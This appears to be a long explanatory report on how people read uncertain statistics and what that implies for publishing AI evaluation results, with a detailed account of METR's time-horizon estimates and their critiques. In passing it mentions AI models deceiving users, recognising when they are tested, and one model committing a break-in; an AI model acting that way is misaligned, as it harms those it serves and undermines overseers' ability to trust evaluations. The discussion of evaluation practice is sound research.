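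*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12. Neither format ever increased trust, so publishers shouldn't expect disclosing uncertainty to do so.

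Other findings are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers earlier surveys in which 8–20% of people took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, although 25–49% took it as a sign of honesty and competence. BBC readers also already thought highly of the statisticians, and AI companies may not be as well regarded.

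Fear of losing trust is a weak reason to withhold an uncertain result. People should trust a number somewhat less when it is uncertain. The evidence favours ranges over vague caveats, although California's SB 53 permits either.

### Counts instead of percentages

Readers of a test result often need to know what share of positive results are correct, which is difficult to work out from percentages. In a standard exercise, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and about 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive then has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, which is the test's positive predictive value.

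*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the same problem in natural frequencies. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 test positive. So of the 1,030 women who test positive (80 + 950), 80 have cancer.

Counts help because they already include the base rate. Each percentage refers to a different group (all women, women with cancer, women without cancer), so the reader has to weight them before combining them. With counts, the small number of true positives already reflects how rare cancer is, and the reader needs only one addition and one division.

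Gigerenzer and Hoffrage first showed the benefit of natural frequencies in 1995. In their experiments, people solved 22% of Bayesian reasoning problems with probabilities and 48% with natural frequencies, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the gain, though it was smaller when both formats came with pictures. This meta-analysis found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

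*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* concludes from this research that people can reason well about probability when the information is in a suitable form. This is too optimistic as a general claim, because three-quarters of people still fail. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into percentages and then got confused by the harder calculation.

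These experiments asked people to calculate the answer, but a publisher can print it. A teacher who reads "of 109 flagged essays, AI wrote 9" doesn't have to calculate anything. A detector company doesn't know how many students in a particular class use AI, but it could give the counts for several plausible base rates and let the teacher choose the closest. Pictures may also help people who struggle with numbers. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes research in which grids showing natural frequencies helped patients with poor number skills the most.

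### Better decisions and the cost of false alarms

Joslyn and her student Jared LeClerc studied whether people make better decisions when they know the probabilities. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports in detail an experiment in which 304 participants, recruited from psychology courses, managed a town's winter roads in a computer game. Each night they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Good decisions could earn them real money, and the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six.

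In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), all participants saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some saw only that, while others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Another group also got advice from a system that applied the best policy for deciding whether to salt.

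Among students who started with the more accurate forecasts, those given only a temperature fell an average of $330 a night short of the best possible decisions. The shortfall was $223 for those given a probability as a percentage and $205 for those given it as a count, and both groups trusted the forecasts more than the temperature-only group did. Students given advice without a probability fell $293 short, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the temperature alone. These students, at least, used the numbers better than the advice, which bears on schemes that give the public only a conclusion, such as "low risk", and reserve the numbers for experts.

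The benefit disappeared among people who started with forecasts that had twice the error. Their decisions and trust remained worse even after the forecasts improved, so a run of poor early results could do lasting harm.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a second experiment, which measured the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore warnings after false alarms. Participants again received advice about salting, but the penalty was now $5,000, so the best policy was to salt at a 20% chance of freezing. The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the system advised salting. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of 60 nights. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means the advice had no effect on people's choices, and higher scores mean they followed it more.

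| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Nights with this advice | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 1.00 |

The nine additional false alarms at the 10% setting made people less likely to follow the advice, an effect the researchers called moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But fewer alarms didn't always increase compliance. At the 40% setting, the system missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and the advice no longer had any effect on average.

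Among people who received advice without probabilities, raising the trigger from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the trigger at 20% and adding the probability of freezing improved decisions and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. A gatekeeper who withholds weak warnings to preserve the public's trust is raising the trigger. In this experiment, issuing the warnings with their probabilities worked better.

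The students saw the outcome every morning, but the public may never learn whether an AI warning was false. The false-alarm rates also ranged only from 53% to 68%, and some AI detectors could have much higher rates. Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. LeClerc cites interviews in which people gave past false alarms as a reason they didn't evacuate before hurricanes, but also an analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

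### AI scores and risk estimates

There appear to be few controlled studies of how lay people read AI detector scores or AI risk estimates, and the closest work from 2025 and 2026 is only indirectly relevant. *LayLens* (2025) surveyed 15 people who had used a tool that explains why an image might be a deepfake. They preferred simplified explanations to complex ones in 65% of cases, but the survey didn't test whether they understood a probability score.

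*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among people with little knowledge of the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Newcomers' estimates may be easier to change, but the audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group. The study measured persuasion, not how well people read a probability.

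News reports give some idea of how teachers use detector scores. In September 2025, a Maryland teacher accused a 17-year-old student of using AI and sent her a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability of AI use, according to Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Taken literally, that score means she probably didn't use AI.

Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reported that educators were confused by scores from Turnitin's AI detector within six weeks of its launch. Turnitin now withholds scores below 20% to reduce unfounded accusations, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*. This may protect some students, but it doesn't help teachers interpret higher scores.

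Presenting a score more clearly doesn't help if nobody has checked what it means. A score of 90% is a probability only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the items with that score are AI-made. Researchers usually report how well deepfake detectors separate real from fake, and few examine calibration, according to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026). Even a calibrated detector can mislead in a new setting. Schnell points out that if its makers calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, its probabilities may be wrong for a class in which few students use AI. A wrong probability would also mislead an expert who saw only the score.

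### Errors that better formats don't fix

People often fail to take in how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some readers an unemployment figure with a range half as wide as the original, and others the same figure with a range twice as wide as the original. Readers found the figure about equally uncertain in each case. Kerr and colleagues showed some British adults a forecast of about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081. These adults rated the forecast no more uncertain than did people who saw only the 591.

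A reader who learns that a model misbehaved in 3% of runs may see little difference between a range of 0.6% to 8.5%, from 100 runs, and one of about 2% to 4%, from 1,000 runs. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers lacked the context to judge whether a range was wide or narrow, so a plain statement that 100 runs is too few to estimate the rate precisely might help. Removing the range would not help, because these readers already almost ignore it.

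Printing the numerical range beside the phrase doesn't fully prevent misreading either. Of the people who saw "very likely (greater than 90%)", 63% still gave estimates that didn't match the definition. FERN reports that one of the researchers attributed some of the misreading to people's existing opinions about climate change. A clearer format is unlikely to change those opinions.

The best evidence for withholding a probability comes from the road-salting game. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, salting was the better choice, but people who saw the probability chose to salt less often than people who saw only a temperature. A risk of about one in five apparently seemed too small to justify the cost of salting. Many AI safety findings could likewise combine a low probability with a very large potential loss. In LeClerc's follow-up experiments, participants made the best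 decisions when they received both the probability and advice on what to do.

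## Do experts read uncertain results better?

If members of the public often misread probabilities, a gatekeeper may prefer to show uncertain results only to vetted experts. That policy assumes that experts make fewer mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1970s, mostly on clinicians and scientists, and many of those experts got basic questions wrong. Some experts judge probabilities very well, but they get regular feedback that AI evaluators often lack.

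### How doctors interpret a positive test

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School to solve this problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive, and you know nothing about their symptoms, how likely are they to have the disease? According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), only 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95%.

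The answer is easier to see in natural frequencies. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people (5%) also test positive. So only one of the about 51 people who test positive is ill, or about 2%.

The doctors had some excuse, because the question is incomplete. It doesn't give the share of sick people the test detects, and 2% is correct only if the test detects all of them. Doctors at the time also disagreed about what "false-positive rate" meant. If it meant that 5% of positive results were false, 95% would be the right answer.

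Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at one hospital in 2014. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 14 of 61 doctors, other staff and medical students (23%) got it right. With so few people, the confidence interval runs from about 14% to 35%, so the apparent improvement since 1978 could be chance. Fully qualified attending physicians did about as well as everyone else, with 6 of 25 correct.

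Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, removed most of the ambiguity by telling 553 primary care practitioners, mostly doctors, that the test caught every case and correctly cleared 95% of healthy people. The median estimate of the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease was still 95%. For a negative result, the median estimate was 5%, although the correct answer was zero and required no arithmetic, since the test missed nobody.

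In the same survey, practitioners read descriptions of four ordinary patients and estimated each one's chance of disease before and after a test. Their median estimates were far above the ranges the researchers drew from medical studies.

| Suspected condition | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: practitioners | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
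| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |

Most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of breast cancer by somewhere between 13 and 33. Someone who starts with an estimate of 5% and applies that correctly will end up between 41% and 63%, so the practitioners' answer of 50% was reasonable given their inaccurate starting estimate. For the heart patient, they also greatly overestimated how much a positive result raises the odds. A positive stress test roughly doubles the odds of ischemia, but their answers implied that it multiplied them by about 21.

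How common a disease is among a certain kind of patient is medical knowledge, so these experts were wrong about their own subject. Morgan and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, which see sicker patients. People who spend their days trying to make AI models misbehave could likewise come to overestimate how often models misbehave. The practitioners also had to answer from memory. In everyday work, a doctor can use a calculator to estimate the chance of a few conditions, such as cardiac ischemia, though figures for many others are hard to find. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI models deceive their users, so an AI expert has to guess.

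### Whether medical experience helps

Few studies give experts and non-experts the same problems. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) compared 30 physicians with 56 psychology and medical students on eight problems about positive tests. Participants also said how certain they were of each answer, and their scores combined accuracy and certainty on a scale from −4 (always wrong and very certain) to +4 (always right and very certain). Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, but the difference was not statistically significant.

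Senior physicians and specialists averaged −0.15, better than the −1.24 average of resident physicians, who are still in training. Experience may have taught the senior group to take base rates into account, or people who reason well may be more likely to reach senior posts. But there were only 11 residents, and an earlier survey of doctors found that the ability to interpret a positive result didn't vary with clinical experience. The comparison with students also puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because psychology students study statistics.

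The way a problem is written can matter more than who reads it. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard question as counts and gave it to Stanford students with an average age of under 20, who did far better than the Harvard staff had. But most clinicians, like most lay people, still get such problems wrong when they are written as counts. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* analysed 681 answers to a similar problem and found that 21% were correct when the problem used counts (natural frequencies), compared with 9% when it used percentages.

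Quiz questions may also make doctors look worse than they are. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* examined how physicians responded to tests they had ordered for their own patients. When they had thought disease unlikely, or had ordered the test only to reassure someone, they tended to treat an abnormal result as normal and do nothing more. Someone who respects base rates would do the same, and this is often right, though it depends on the physician's first guess being sound.

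Clinicians also did fairly well in *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error*. Dutch and Norwegian clinicians saw a patient's score, the cutoff for concern and a picture of the measurement error. Most of them overestimated the chance that the patient was above the cutoff, but the average estimate was close to the truth and the vast majority of decisions were correct. People who know an AI test might interpret its results similarly well if they saw a cutoff and a picture of the error.

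When only experts see the evidence, everyone else depends on their account of it. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites research on AIDS counsellors who advised people at low risk of infection. Most said false positives never happen, and half said a positive test made infection certain. A client who had seen the error rates could have questioned these claims.

### Scientists and error bars

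Doctors don't usually calculate probabilities at work, but many scientists publish error bars, the lines on a chart that show uncertainty around an average. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, a 2005 study by Belia and colleagues, tested people who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals. Participants saw two averages with error bars and adjusted the gap between the averages until it was just statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. Belia and colleagues concluded from 473 responses that many leading researchers had "severe misconceptions" about error bars.

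One of the problems was that they didn't adequately distinguish two common kinds of bar. Some charts show 95% confidence intervals, which usually extend about two standard errors on each side of the average, while others show a single standard error on each side. (The standard error measures how much an average would vary if someone repeated the study.) Suppose two AI models have average harm scores with equally long bars that just touch. If $d$ is the gap between the averages and $SE$ is the standard error of each, the strength of the evidence for a real difference is

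$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2} \times SE}$$

If the bars are confidence intervals, $d$ is 3.92 standard errors and $z$ is about 2.8, so chance would produce a gap this large about 6 times in 1,000. If the bars are standard errors, $d$ is 2 standard errors and $z$ is about 1.4, so chance would produce a gap this large about 16 times in 100. The charts look identical, but the evidence that the models differ is strong in the first case and weak in the second.

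This formula is also valid only if the two averages come from separate samples. The researchers often overlooked this condition, which is a serious mistake in AI testing because two models usually answer the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so comparing the models question by question can remove that source of noise and may show a clear difference even when the separate error bars overlap.

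Another mistake is to confuse the precision of an average with the spread of individual outcomes. Suppose 1,000 volunteers do a laboratory exercise with help from an AI model and another 1,000 do it without. The first group averages 52 points and the second 50. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 52 | 50 |
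| 95% confidence interval for the average | 51.4 to 52.6 | 49.4 to 50.6 |
| Range containing 95% of individual scores | about 32 to 72 | about 30 to 70 |

If you picked one volunteer at random from each group, the one with AI help would have the higher score only about 56% of the time. But a chart of the confidence intervals shows two short bars far apart, and a reader could easily think that nearly everyone with AI help did better. Testing four times as many people would halve the width of the confidence intervals, but the individual scores would overlap just as much. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, studied how showing confidence intervals or the range of individual scores affects readers' beliefs about the size of an effect.

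Experts can misread uncertain results too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the precision of the average, the spread of outcomes, or both. Those who saw only the precision, which scientists usually publish, could significantly overestimate a treatment's effect. Showing both gave people a more accurate view of the results and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of them.

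Experts can also draw very different conclusions from the same data. UMass Amherst describes a test in which cognitive psychologists analysed memory experiments, using any method they liked, and estimated the probability that memory strength differed between two conditions. For most data sets, the 27 respondents' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, researchers produced 1,253 statistical models, and those with more expertise in methods didn't agree more closely than those with less. A gatekeeper who shows a weak result to only one expert may get a confident answer without learning that another expert would have said the opposite.

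### Experts who judge probabilities well

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. When they give a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Canadian intelligence analysts have also done well when researchers checked their forecasts against events, though they tended to be too cautious.

US intelligence agencies have sponsored tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the chances of world events, such as whether the UN would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into special teams and called them superforecasters. If their success had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they became more accurate. The organisers chose them by their prediction scores, which is a very different test from professional standing.

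Frequent and prompt feedback helps explain why forecasters do well. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and knows by the next day whether it rained. Over a year this produces hundreds of comparisons, enough to reveal a habit of saying 90% when 70% would be right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and overconfidence raises the score. Someone who says 95% about events that happen 60% of the time will average 0.36, while someone who says 60% will average 0.24.

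Doctors often get worse feedback. Morgan and colleagues' survey described a man with no urinary pain, whose chance of a urinary infection was at most 8.3% even after a positive test. Still, 71% of practitioners would have given him antibiotics. He would probably have stayed well with or without the drugs, and his doctor might have taken this as proof that the diagnosis was correct.

Experience without such checks can leave people overconfident. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes mixed evidence on whether experience improves calibration. Experts predict more accurately than other people, but they also make more precise claims, which can cancel out the benefit and leave them wrong more often than they expect.

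Skill learned from feedback can also fail when the task changes. *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise* (2016) cites an experiment on the winner's curse, the tendency for an auction's winner to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Participants learned to avoid overpaying by bidding less. When more bidders joined, the participants didn't reduce their bids enough and began overpaying again.

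### How much feedback AI evaluators get

AI evaluators can get good feedback on some questions. If someone thinks that 3 bad outcomes in 100 runs reflect a true rate near 3%, they can predict the result of another 1,000 runs and soon check the prediction. People who build detectors of AI-written text can test them on texts already known to be written by a human or an AI. On these narrow questions, an evaluator could become as well calibrated as a weather forecaster.

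Reviewers get much poorer feedback on what a test result means for the real world, which is usually what officials want to know. Severe harms are rare, so a reviewer could underestimate the risk for years before anything went wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated reviewer gave the main danger in each of Anthropic's regular risk reports a 1% chance of occurring before the next report. Even with four reports a year, the reviewer would expect to see such a danger occur only about once in 25 years, far too rarely to learn from.

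The feedback evaluators do get can also be slow or hard to interpret. Anthropic did not learn until August 2026 about a break-in that one of its models committed in January. If a developer acts on a warning and fixes the model, nobody finds out what the unfixed model would have done. Models also change quickly, so what an evaluator learned from one generation may not apply to the next, as with the bidders who moved to a larger auction. For example, those lessons could be misleading if the new model recognises tests more often than its predecessor did.

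Studies from 2025 and 2026 that test how accurately AI researchers or officials interpret evaluation results are hard to find. Recent work has paid more attention to calculating the results correctly. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares ways of calculating confidence intervals from small samples. Calculating an interval correctly does not show how readers will interpret it.

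Public disagreements are weaker evidence than the medical and scientific studies, because they show that specialists can disagree about the same material but not how often each of them is right. AI experts have disagreed over how to read METR's time-horizon graph, and senior staff at Anthropic argued on both sides of the company's August 2026 risk rating. The studies are the best available guide, and they give little reason to assume that AI experts avoid the same mistakes.

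### What vetting leaves out

A good reader of uncertain results needs to know the subject, reason well about probability, and have no stake in the answer. A person can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others. Vetting usually checks whether someone knows the subject and will keep the material secret.

Subject knowledge is still very valuable. In the medical questions, each test was assumed to look for the right disease, but an AI evaluation may not measure what it is supposed to. A biologist may see that success at a harmless laboratory task is weak evidence about a dangerous one, and a security specialist can tell from a transcript whether a model really broke into a system or only reported that it had. Most members of the public could not make those judgments from the raw evidence. This is the best argument for showing experts the full record, but they may be no better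 than the public at judging what 3 bad outcomes in 100 runs imply.

Skill with probability is easier to test than subject knowledge, and people can learn it. According to AHRQ, a US government health agency, medical students may learn about test accuracy but lack clinical training in probability. Hefter and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers also did somewhat better on the medical problems (correlation 0.21). The data scientists' mistakes show that formal training in statistics doesn't guarantee good judgment. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) raises the possibility that scientists and statisticians trust their own reasoning even more than lay people do, and so are less likely to check it.

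A stake in the answer can distort the judgment even of someone with both kinds of skill. *Statistical Rigor and the Perils of Chance* points out that scientists hope to confirm their theories, both for the pleasure of being right and because positive results lead to publications and promotion. In AI, a developer's employee may hold shares in the company, and an outside evaluator may need its cooperation for the next test. A researcher who has spent years warning about a danger has a reputation to protect and may too readily accept weak evidence of that danger.

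The Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks include other developers and key vendors. Staff at these companies may understand an AI safety test better than almost anyone, but their employers could gain or lose money depending on how people interpret the results. A university statistician with no ties to the industry would have less reason to favour either interpretation, but might not know that the model had recognised it was being tested.

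## What happened when uncertain AI scores were published, hidden or restricted?

Publishing a weak result is one way to get both a subject specialist and an independent statistician to look at it. METR does this with its time horizon estimates. Turnitin, by contrast, hides the lowest scores from its AI-writing detector, and some of the best help with suspected deepfakes is available only to selected users.

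### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR first times skilled professionals on a suite of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

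The AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

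METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly draws task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Sampling starts with families because a model that fails one task often fails similar ones.

In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors used Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. Its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. The author had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

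The interval was so wide because the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours. Opus 4.5 could already do most of the short ones, so the point where its success rate fell to half depended on a handful of long tasks. If a random draw of tasks left out several of its failures, the estimate would rise sharply, because there was little data at longer times to limit it. This is also why the interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 4.2) than below it (2.7). Running the model another thousand times on the same tasks would hardly have helped, since METR needed more long tasks, which are expensive to build and time.

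### How people misread the chart

METR's chart of each model's horizon against its release date became famous. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

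In February 2026 METR added its estimate for Opus 4.6, and Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the reaction as going from feverish to panicked. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the interval, after a later correction, as 5.3 to 66 hours and warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but she still concluded from the new result that her forecasts were too conservative. Her approach seems right, because even an estimate too noisy to quote can be good evidence that an earlier guess was too low or too high.

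Many readers were less careful. Sydney Von Arx of METR, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, told *MIT Technology Review* that people were over-interpreting the chart in several ways. Marcus's early critique, *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected that social media posts had applied a finding about software to tasks in general, which the paper itself had not done. The January note corrected this and several other misreadings.

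| Misreading | Correction |
|---|---|
| A model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. | The hours measure how long a human would take. When models succeed, they are usually much faster. |
| The estimate is precise enough to rank models that are close together. | A gap of 10% or 20% between two models means little. |
| The horizon applies to all kinds of work. | Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about two minutes. |
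| People can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. | Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. |
| Doubling the horizon doubles how much work AI can automate. | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix. |
| The 80% horizon is separate evidence of progress. | It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. |

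The phrase "succeeds half the time" is easy to misunderstand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns a failed task may therefore be wasting time, because the model may never succeed. The page also explains that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and that an expert who knows the code would often be faster.

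When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a warning on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The earlier studies of error ranges suggest that readers can't judge where a measure stops working from an interval alone.

### What specialists found wrong with the estimates

METR's curve-fitting software mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Later that month, METR published another note testing how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

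| Choice or source of error | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction, already included in the interval |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out the tasks that are public | Usually a change of 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
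| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

One of the note's tests altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved on its real record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A model could therefore get a longer measured horizon by making careless mistakes on easy tasks.

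The human times are also rough. The note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are usually partly due to chance.

Most of these alternatives lowered the estimates for recent models but left them within the published intervals. The intervals therefore reflected the uncertainty reasonably well, but the published estimates were probably a little too high.

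*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post by an outsider from 29 November, later found an effect in the other direction. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, although a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler calculated that counting these failures would raise the horizons by 28–47%, and wrote nearly all of the code with AI. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and a consistent error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, or how long the best models' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

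Nguyen and Fithian questioned how to interpret METR's time horizons. METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps look the same size on the chart. Their method also predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

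The specialists mostly agree with the January note, which treated the long-run trend as much more reliable than any single model's score. A trend that covers horizons from seconds to hours can hold despite errors of a factor of two, but errors that grow over time could still distort it. The January note mentions a colleague's worry that most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the measured speedup in progress in 2025.

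### Where the measure stands after November 2026

METR replaced much of its evidence on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The long-run trend described in January was one doubling every six or seven months.

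The update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR acknowledged that there were few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new suite were estimates.

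The chart now covers a wider range of ability, but the human task times behind it have become less reliable. Paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. Estimates are cheaper, but the March note had already found them noisier than measured times.

A day after the update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use by their own staff. By Faisal's account, the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam got those estimates by converting scores on a different index into METR horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR had long warned on its page that its tasks are much tidier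 than real jobs, so a large gap was to be expected, and Naam's criticism applies mainly to forecasters who ignored that warning.

### What secrecy would have changed

If METR had shown its estimates only to vetted experts, the posts that applied them to all human work could not have been written, and journalists could not have reported a 12-hour horizon without its interval. The public corrections have not ended such mistakes. The headline of Faisal's article says that AI can finish a week's worth of human work, without mentioning how often it succeeds.

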